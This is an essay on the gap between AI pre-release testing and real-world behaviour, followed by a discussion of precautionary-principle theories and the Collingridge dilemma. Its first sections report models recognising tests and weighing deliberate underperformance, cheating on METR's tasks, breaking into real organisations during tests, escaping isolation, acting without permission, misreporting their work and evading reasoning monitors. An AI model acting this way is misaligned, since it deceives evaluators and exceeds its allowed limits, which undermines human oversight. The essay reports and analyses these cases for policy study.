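The evaluation gap is the difference between how an AI system performs in tests before release and how it behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues write that performance in such tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Tests can miss harm, but they can also make a model look more useful than it is, because real jobs are messier than test questions.

They give three main reasons for the gap. Many tests do not measure the skill they are meant to measure. Even a sound measurement may not carry over to real use, where people use a model in different ways. And nobody can think of every way in which a general-purpose model might fail.

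In one experiment, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm and empathetic, then compared them with ordinary counterparts. The two groups had similar scores on standard benchmarks, but the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on other questions. Their errors included promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. A developer that made its chatbot friendlier and repeated only the usual benchmarks would have missed this increase.

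Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only during deployment, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers found the errors without a public release, and a developer that knew to look could find them too. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study that better supports their conclusion. In that study, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers over the course of more than 300,000 real interactions.

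The gap is harder to close when a model can distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common since January 2025, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. During tests of OpenAI's o3, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test. In one case it considered doing badly on purpose so that it would be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

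If a model breaks into a system during a test, the evaluator has found a real capability, even if the model recognised the test. But if it recognised the test and behaved well, she has learned little about its behaviour elsewhere, and repeating the test 10,000 times adds almost nothing. Similarly, when a cook recognises the health inspector and washes his hands, she learns that he knows how to do it but not whether he usually does.

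These experiments date from before December 2025 and used artificial settings, some of which researchers designed to provoke such behaviour. The concern remains with newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". He expects that OpenAI's later models will always recognise tests unless the company changes its approach. One increase between two models is weak evidence for that prediction, but OpenAI can count only the signs it notices, and a model might recognise a test without showing any.

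### A measurement that gave out

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, summarises a model's abilities with a figure called the 50 percent time horizon. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might take only ten minutes to do a task that would take a person two hours.

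Measuring the time horizon worked fairly well for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated it at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The range is wide, but narrow enough for METR to judge that the model was in line with the trend.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried the same approach on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not get a usable figure because the model often cheated and the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or breaking the rules of the task as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

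| How METR scores an attempt that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest estimate is a long working day, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The 11,400 hours at the top of the middle range would take a person more than five years.

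If a model cheats on a 20-hour task, none of the three scoring rules can show whether it could have done the task honestly. Scoring the attempt as a failure assumes that it could not, and scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempt out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that best show where a capable model starts to fail. METR concluded that none of the resulting figures was a robust measurement.

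METR still had to judge the model, so it looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it inferred that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published less than two weeks later, likewise put the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's inference may well be right, but it relied partly on the trend, and one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from that trend.

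OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report's text. METR says that their review concerned confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But it warns that the public should not treat the report as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information.

METR was somewhat reassured by the model's misbehaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had told METR. If a later model were caught misbehaving less often, METR might worry more. That model could be better behaved or better at escaping notice, and METR thinks that ordinary tests before release cannot show which. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. By November 2026 Anthropic had given METR and some other outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models, as Johnson (2026) reported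 in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. That might help, but it is too early to know.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several developers found that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company. In September Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. In several of these cases, a test of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack led to a real one.

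These break-ins were less serious than the irreversible danger that physicists at CERN had to rule out, and some had an ordinary cause. Meta said an outside firm had set up a test incorrectly, which let its model reach the internet. Better isolation would prevent that kind of accident, but it would also make the test less like real use, since many customers want a model that can go online. Evaluators can build imitations of websites and company networks, but a model may recognise them as imitations.

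Isolation can also fail. In September, a model that OpenAI was training and had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. A pre-release test would have come too late to prevent this, because the model had not yet reached that stage.

Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. If each happened in a single run, someone who checked only 10,000 runs at random would have had about a one-in-five chance of seeing any of them. Google disclosed its cases about four months after they happened, following questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. A test can look clean to outsiders for a long time if nobody reads the records, or if those who read them do not publish what they found.

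### Tests that have changed decisions

Testing can stop a model's release, as it did in 2026. In April, Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic considered the model's cybersecurity abilities too advanced for a broad release. It gave access to selected partners instead, so that they could strengthen their defences before others had similar models. Only two months later, in June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Fortune, 2026).

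OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it said that internal tests had led it to shelve the model's release, which had been planned for October. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and notes that the *Wall Street Journal* report did not name the two evaluations.

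Jain said that OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up on difficult tasks, but that a model that keeps trying is also more likely to go beyond what the user has allowed. The fault was therefore connected to something customers would pay for, which makes the decision to hold the model back more impressive.

OpenAI only had to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor on the same tests, not predict how much harm it would do in use. Such a comparison can be informative even when neither score predicts real-world behaviour, much as a badly adjusted bathroom scale can show that someone has gained weight. The comparison becomes unreliable if the newer model is better at recognising tests, because it may then score better without behaving any better in use. This problem does not undermine OpenAI's decision, because GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, but it would matter more for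 a model that passed.

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did pass. OpenAI launched it on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), seven weeks after shelving 6.1. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that 6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. 6.1 had also fallen short on honest reporting, among other things. OpenAI decided that it could manage the faults its tests had found in 6.2, and released the model with stronger monitoring and other safeguards.

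These cases do not show how often tests miss a dangerous model. Developers can announce the models their tests stopped, but they cannot count the faults their tests missed.

Developers also test the safeguards around a model, and those results can delay a release too. On 30 November Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, a separate decision from delaying the training of its next model. Its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, had not met the standard it wanted for more capable models. Johnson reported that Anthropic had also restricted its employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

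## The precautionary principle and the objections to it

OpenAI applied its own standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without proof that the model would harm anyone. Supporters of the precautionary principle want a general rule for such decisions, so that the outcome does not depend on who is in charge.

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts. The damage condition describes the harm that an activity might cause, and the knowledge condition describes how strong the evidence of a causal link has to be. The remedy is the action to take when both conditions hold, which can range from paying for research to stopping the activity. Per Sandin had published a similar analysis in 1999, in which he also asked whether each version requires the remedy or merely allows it.

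The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle are Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration and the 1998 Wingspread Statement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe met to write the Wingspread Statement.

| | Rio Principle 15 | Wingspread Statement |
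|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Knowledge condition | A threat, without "full scientific certainty" | A threat, even if some causes and effects are "not fully established scientifically" |
| Remedy | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Somebody should take precautionary measures, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |

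A food regulator who applied the Rio Declaration's wording to health could not refuse to put a warning label on a sweetener merely because the rat studies left room for doubt. She could still refuse because labels cost too much, or without giving a reason. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that people who take no precautions comply fully with Rio as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their excuse.

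The Wingspread Statement requires the regulator to take precautions but doesn't specify which ones. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds. For the sweetener, the regulator could keep it off the market, limit the dose to make kidney damage less likely, offer regular users kidney tests to catch damage early, or make the company pay into a fund for treatment. The statement also doesn't specify who pays for the precautions or how much evidence is needed to establish a threat. Turner and Hartzell tried to make the wording more precise and concluded that each clarification made the principle less plausible.

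The three parts help locate disagreements. Ethics Unwrapped accepts that AI meets the damage condition, because many experts think it could do enormous harm, but doubts that it meets the knowledge condition, because the same experts disagree so much. That doubt has force under a version of the principle that requires good evidence of a causal link, but little under the Rio version, which was written for cases where the science is unsettled.

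### Too weak to matter

Critics often argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial and strong versions contradict themselves. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks rules like the Rio Declaration's are trivial because everyone already follows them. People buy smoke alarms, for example, without being certain that their house will burn down.

Governments have not always taken precautions against uncertain harms, as people do when they buy smoke alarms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many historical cases there was some evidence of harm, but opponents of regulation successfully argued that nobody had proved it. A rule against using lack of proof as a reason not to regulate would have made a difference.

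Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, develops the weak version into the meta-precautionary principle. This rule for choosing other rules excludes any that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Suppose a law lets a regulator act only after she has shown that a measure's expected benefits exceed its expected costs. She needs a probability of harm to calculate the benefits, and under uncertainty she has no reliable one. Steel's principle is a reason to change that law, although it wouldn't determine whether she should ban the sweetener.

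### Forbidding action and inaction alike

Sunstein mainly criticises the strong version of the precautionary principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he describes it as a rule under which minimal evidence of a threat creates something like a presumption in favour of strict controls. His examples include the Wingspread Statement and the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, which suggested that activities should not go ahead when people do not fully understand their possible harms.

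He objects that controls carry risks too. If the regulator bans the sweetener, some users will go back to sugar, and a few of them may develop diabetes, which is a leading cause of kidney failure. A rule against anything that might damage people's kidneys therefore forbids both selling the sweetener and banning it.

Defenders answer that Sunstein has picked an extreme version of the principle, since most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Both points are fair, but they don't help when the dangers on each side are severe. Requiring a fixed minimum of evidence before the principle applies doesn't solve the problem either. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution would itself cause harm also meets that minimum.

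Sandin suggested that a precaution is always against something in particular. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel objects that anyone deciding whether surgeons should routinely prescribe antibiotics has no good reason to ignore resistance.

Steel's own answer is to make the precaution proportional to the threat, which he divides into tests of consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also condemn it. Among consistent precautions, the most efficient is the one that costs least.

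He argues that climate change, one of his examples, could severely harm many millions of people, while a carbon tax strong enough to limit it would reduce world output in 2050 by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent. A rule against causing catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. For the sweetener, the regulator would have to compare the evidence about kidneys with the evidence about sugar. If both pass the test she used to justify a ban, she has to give up the ban and look for a milder measure, perhaps a label.

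### When delay costs lives

The paralysis objection is hardest to answer when a dangerous technology might also save a great many lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building AI systems far more capable than people is better compared to surgery for severe heart disease than to Russian roulette, because the patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

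His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

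Governments are more likely to face a choice about when to launch than a choice between now and never. In Bostrom's models, safety research gradually reduces the danger while people go on dying of other causes. A year of research might, for example, remove a tenth of the remaining danger. As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if the percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch is larger than the percentage of people who die that year.

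| Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after a year | Proportional rise in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 45 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 18 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 4.5 percent | About 0.5 percent |

Bostrom's basic models assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year. At that rate, people should wait if the risk is 50 percent and launch if it is 5 percent, and the break-even point is 20 percent. But about 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the world's population. The assumed death rate gives the right average lifespan but makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. At the real rate, waiting a year would clearly be worthwhile if the risk were 20 percent.

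Even with the higher death rate, Bostrom finds that under many of his assumptions the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. A launch that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from existing, a loss he leaves for other work. In a preface to the paper, he says that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering important factors he does not cover. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

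Steel's consistency test applies to the lives that AI might save. Take a rule that forbids any action that could, on credible evidence, lead to ten million or more deaths. Suppose the rule forbids training a very capable model, and that the AI progress lost by halting would have prevented one death in 50. A ten-year halt would then lead to about 12 million deaths, so the rule would forbid the halt as well. A three-month halt would lead to about 310,000 deaths, so the rule would allow it. If two weeks of testing gave the same protection as the three-month halt, efficiency would favour the testing.

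The result depends on how severe a harm must be to meet the damage condition. If the rule forbids only what might cause human extinction, it probably allows the ten-year halt too. In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson complains that Steel never defines "catastrophic" and gives no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. He also suspects that Steel counts harms more than once. Under Steel's approach, scientists may call a product dangerous on weaker evidence, and regulators then apply a cautious rule to their findings. Regulators could limit this by asking scientists for the evidence itself and using the rule to determine how much is enough.

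### Peterson's axioms

Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He considered people who can rank outcomes by likelihood but cannot give exact probabilities. He called an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution, whether or not anyone dies. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) sets out the four conditions in the strongest form of Peterson's proof.

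| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Precaution | If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely |
| Dominance | Never prefer an act if another would turn out at least as well whatever happens |
| Total order | Rank all the acts without going round in circles, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
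| Archimedes | If a good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it |

To illustrate the Archimedean condition, suppose a gamble gives equal chances of winning 10, winning 5, losing 5 and losing 10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the second best lowers the average result by 0.5. Moving ten points from the worst outcome to the second worst raises it by 0.5, so the two changes cancel out.

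Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy both precaution and the other three conditions. He found those three reasonable, so he concluded that people should not use precaution to choose between actions, although it might still guide their beliefs.

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but disputes its assumptions. He argues that the proof applies only when people can list every possible outcome, whereas precaution is often about outcomes nobody foresaw, such as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer. He also argues that supporters of precaution would all reject the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof. They think some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for them, so it is unsurprising that the condition contradicts their principle.

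People drive to weddings although they might die on the way, and most of us think they are right to go. Someone who replies that no benefit can offset a fatal outcome has to say that the danger of the drive is negligible, and the reply then depends heavily on how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

Boyer-Kassem's best argument against Peterson's precaution condition does not depend on anyone's values. A repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can choose between two methods, either of which may kill them. Boyer-Kassem ranks the possible situations only by likelihood, and the probabilities here are invented to make the example easier to follow. Suppose method X is fatal in five situations, each with a probability of 8 percent, and method Y is fatal in one situation with a probability of 20 percent. X kills the team 40 percent of the time and Y 20 percent, so Y is clearly safer. But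 Peterson's condition favours X, because it compares only the most likely fatal situation for each method, which is 8 percent against 20.

This example shows that supporters of precaution should reject Peterson's version of it, though he had claimed that none of them reasonably could. A regulator who followed it would look at the most likely way an AI model could cause a disaster and ignore ten slightly less likely ones. Boyer-Kassem expects that a rule covering all the fatal outcomes would avoid the contradiction, but he doesn't supply one or claim to have proved that precaution is coherent.

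### Mere possibility and maximin

Manson criticized what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify measures to prevent it. The principle resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. The usual reply to Pascal is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, training a powerful AI model might destroy humanity, but so might a future pandemic that only such a model could stop. The catastrophe principle would therefore require us both to train the model and not to train it.

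The obvious repair is to require more evidence of a threat, but Turner and Hartzell point out that this requirement can be too strict. A regulator who needs strong evidence before she calls something a threat can no longer use the principle under uncertainty, the situation it was meant for.

Stephen Gardiner (2006) tried to find a middle way with a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Used everywhere, maximin is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first in order to avoid the 5, even if there is a 99 percent chance of getting the 15. Gardiner therefore confined the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

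- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition is his answer to Manson, since it lets regulators dismiss threats that are merely conceivable. It doesn't provide a way to recognise realistic threats, and courts have had to work that out. David Resnik, who defends a similar requirement, would look for precedents, analogies and a fit with what scientists already know. By these tests, a serious cyberattack by an AI model is realistic, because several models broke into real organisations in 2026. Human extinction has no precedent, so the case for treating it as realistic has to rest on analogy and theory.

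Gardiner's conditions fit buying insurance well, but Steel thinks they fit too few hard cases. A cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe is justified under almost any sensible rule, so such cases do not show which rule to follow when the precaution is expensive or may fail. Sunstein similarly objects that real environmental decisions usually involve hard trade-offs.

Cautious rules can also conflict with each other in harder cases. In an example by Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and officials could add iron acetate, which would somewhat harm animals that drink from the lake. Scientists have three theories about what would happen. Hansson scores the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

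| | Iron acetate would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result is −17 if officials treat the lake and −12 if they don't, so under maximin they should leave it alone. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best choice in the same situation and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Treating the lake can be worse than doing nothing by at most 5, whereas doing nothing can be worse than treating it by 7, so under this rule they should treat it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Bostrom's heart patient faces the same kind of choice, and the two rules could lead her to different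 decisions about the operation.

### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues narrowed the damage condition instead. They reserved precaution for ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, and left everything else to ordinary risk management. They applied the principle to genetically modified crops, which can multiply and spread, but generally not to nuclear power, because they thought its accidents would stay local.

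Their main argument is that a small risk of ruin becomes a large one when it is repeated. If each round of an activity has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of surviving 700 rounds is only about half, and it keeps falling towards zero as the rounds continue. A gambler who loses can earn more money and play again, but nobody recovers from ruin, so the average result of a single round is a poor guide. Read adds, in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution because it widens the range of possible harm. He replies to the sceptic's claim that climate change may be milder than expected by pointing out that it may also be much worse.

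The argument from repetition fails if the danger shrinks quickly enough. If the chance of ruin starts at 1 percent and halves with every round, the total chance never reaches 2 percent, however many rounds there are. Whether the danger from new AI models stays roughly constant or shrinks depends on whether safety research keeps up with capability. The danger might also grow with each model.

Critics also objected to the examples Taleb and his colleagues chose. Plant breeders have always released new varieties that can multiply and spread, and many biologists saw no reason to think modern genetic modification carried a special danger of ruin. The American National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the modified crops then on sale were worse for human health than conventional ones. This would not satisfy Taleb and his colleagues, who were worried about rare disasters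 that a few decades of records could easily miss. But if a clean record is such weak evidence, somebody has to decide on other grounds which novelties could cause ruin, and the mathematics of repetition doesn't provide those grounds.

Refusing a technology may also lead to ruin. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as new bioweapons. He and Taleb's group also consider different kinds of loss. Bostrom is concerned with individuals, whom he compares to patients who will die without an operation. Taleb's group would not count 170,000 deaths a day as ruin, because humanity as a whole survives them.

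### Serious harms short of ruin

The sweetener would destroy the kidneys of 2,000 people out of 20 million, which is a serious harm but not ruin in Taleb's sense. The same is true of asbestos. If governments applied the precautionary principle only to threats to humanity's survival, they would give it up for most of the cases that led people to propose it.

Gardiner's rule might still cover the sweetener. People may care little about the gains, because they could easily do without one more sweetener, and kidney failure is unacceptable to the person who suffers it. But a government considering the whole population may well find 2,000 cases acceptable, because it accepts more deaths than that from road traffic. The result therefore depends on whether the person applying the rule considers one kidney patient or all 20 million customers.

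The Rio Declaration and Steel's version cover diffuse threats more easily, because neither requires a catastrophe. The difficulty is meeting the knowledge condition. Diffuse harms leave weak evidence, so a regulator who wants to catch them has to accept many false alarms, which is reasonable only if her remedies impose little burden. A mere suspicion could justify requiring a lender to compare how often its AI model refuses applicants from different groups, but not banning AI from lending.

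The burdens of small remedies also add up. Critics of precaution such as John Graham argue that innovation depends on trial and error, and that past risks led to many of the inventions that now keep people safe. One requirement for a lender's model is a small burden, but fifty requirements for fifty suspected harms might keep a better model off the market. Steel's efficiency test compares the costs of precautions for one threat at a time, so a regulator who applied it fifty times could still impose an excessive total burden.

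### Whether to permit a more capable model

Suppose a company asks its government for permission to train an AI model far more capable than any that exists. The government's advisers think the model could escape the company's control or help attackers do enormous damage. They can describe how this might happen but not how likely it is. They also expect the model to speed up medical research. The government can permit the training, refuse it, or permit it after six months in which the company must improve its security and monitoring.

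| Version | Answer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Any of the three | Whether the government would be using uncertainty as an excuse to put off affordable safeguards |
| Wingspread | Refuse, or at least impose safeguards | Whether the company can prove safety, to a standard that nobody has set |
| Steel | Probably the six-month delay | Whether the harm from the delay would meet the rule's own damage condition |
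| Gardiner | No answer | Whether a refusal would guarantee an acceptable outcome |
| Taleb and colleagues | Refuse, if the model could cause ruin | Whether the harm could spread worldwide and be permanent |

The government may well refuse under both the Wingspread Statement and Taleb's rule. But if the worst the model could do were to help thieves empty bank accounts, Taleb's rule would not apply, while the Wingspread Statement would still put the burden of proof on the company.

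Steel's and Taleb's versions of the principle differ over medical benefits. A government that follows Steel has to ask how many patients might die because of the delay, since those deaths could make the delay fail the consistency test. Under Taleb's rule, no number of cures could make up for a real chance of ruin.

Gardiner's maximin rule does not apply because the case does not meet his conditions. Many people care deeply about the possible cures, and a refusal by one government would not stop companies in other countries from training similar models. If every country with a leading developer agreed to refuse, and their citizens were content with life as it is, maximin would support the refusal, even though the advisers had learned nothing new about the model.

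Bostrom's calculation, which is not a version of the precautionary principle, would often support allowing the model to be trained and then pausing before full deployment. That plan assumes the model does little harm before the pause, but the OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, which suggests that some of the danger may come earlier.

All these answers assume that training is the right thing to control. Bullock (2026) describes the precautionary approach as restricting frontier models until developers can adequately prove them safe, which is much closer to the Wingspread Statement than to Rio. Bullock and Christoph Winter want governments to build up the ability to regulate AI before they restrict it heavily. Bullock also stresses how uncertain most people are about what advanced AI will be like and which dangers it will create. This uncertainty supports an objection to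 every version of the precautionary principle, which is that it does not tell a government what to regulate.

A damage condition and a knowledge condition can establish that a danger is serious enough to act on, but they don't show which measure would reduce it. The regulator in the sweetener case did not have to choose between measures, because there was one product and one company asking to sell it. A government worried about AI could control the computing power used in training, the release of models, their use inside the companies that build them, or the sale of the chips they run on. It could also leave the models alone and make banks and hospitals improve their defences. A limit on computing power might not reduce the danger, because a company with a more efficient training method could stay under the limit and still build the model that worried the advisers.

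## The Collingridge dilemma and Collingridge's own answer

Collingridge expected governments to choose the wrong measure quite often, so he wanted them to prefer measures they could easily correct. Later writers usually quote the dilemma from his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, but leave out most of this advice, as Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

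The dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. People don't know a technology's harmful effects early on, and by the time they do, controlling the technology has become "costly and slow", in Collingridge's words.

Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air. Seventy years later the pollution was obvious, but suburbs, refineries and millions of jobs depended on cars. Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the way an established technology becomes hard to change because so many others have grown to depend on it.

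The two problems need different remedies. Officials in 1908 might have learned something about exhaust fumes from more research, but it would not have helped their successors rebuild Los Angeles around trains. Stronger legal powers would have helped the successors, but the officials of 1908 would not have known what to use them for.

The problems can also make each other worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a study of fisheries by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can catch without depleting the stock, and people who profit from fishing press officials to accept the optimistic estimates. Fleets can therefore overfish even where the law is supposed to stop them. An industry that has grown powerful can resist control directly and can also dispute the evidence that control is necessary.

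### Early or late control

People often cite the dilemma as a reason to regulate early. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use it to defend the European Union's AI Act. They criticise the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". But supporters of the plan could cite the dilemma too, because half of the dilemma is that governments know too little early on to justify control.

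The historical cases that Eguiluz and colleagues describe are mostly examples of late control. It worked in the airline and drug industries, but too late to help the people already hurt. Airlines had been flying passengers for decades before the United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, and the rules became stricter gradually after that. In 1959 an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had about a one-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years the chance in the United States or the European Union has been about one in 29 million, though better engines and navigation also helped. The United States required rigorous drug trials only after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies around the world.

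Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on how quickly people learn about the harm and how quickly the technology becomes harder to control. A bakery can change a flavouring in a few weeks, but moving a railway line is very hard once a town has grown up around it. The dilemma doesn't specify either rate. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge did not define "early" and "late" very precisely. They also warn that the dilemma can encourage the belief that nobody can steer technology, which was not Collingridge's conclusion.

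### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the information problem. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists can never prove a theory but make progress by finding errors, and Collingridge thought the same about decisions. He rejected the view that a decision is rational only if somebody can fully justify it beforehand. He also rejected methods that choose the option with the best average result, because people cannot assign probabilities to outcomes they do not know about.

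Collingridge asked how easily people could correct a wrong decision. A decision is highly corrigible if they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can also repair quickly and cheaply. Somebody therefore has to keep looking for mistakes after the decision. He called this monitoring. (AI researchers use "corrigible" differently, to describe a system that accepts correction.)

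Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of extra electricity in ten years. It can build one large power station or up to twenty small ones. The figures are invented.

| | One large station | Small stations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each | 1,000 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Time to build each | 10 years | 2 years |
| Total cost if the forecast is right | £2 billion | £2.4 billion |
| Total cost if the region needs only half as much | £2 billion | £1.2 billion |

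The small stations cost more if the region needs all of them, because it loses the economies of scale. But their short lead times let the region build a few, watch demand and stop when it has enough. If it builds the large station, it may not find out that the forecast was wrong until it has spent the whole £2 billion.

Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. For the small stations this cost is low, because the region only has to cancel its next order. He advised people who cannot estimate control costs in advance to choose options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less money if they have to abandon one.

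He also wanted choices to be insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistake has little effect on the final result. If demand is half the forecast, a region that builds small stations spends about as much as it would have with a perfect forecast, while one that builds the large station spends £800 million more than it needed to.

Small units also make it easier to change plans. After building ten stations, the region could switch to wind turbines or pay people to insulate their houses. Collingridge wanted several technologies to be available so that nobody had to rely on just one. Genus and Stirling recount that he found nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle to have large units, long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. These features can make a technology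 cheaper when all goes well, but they make mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

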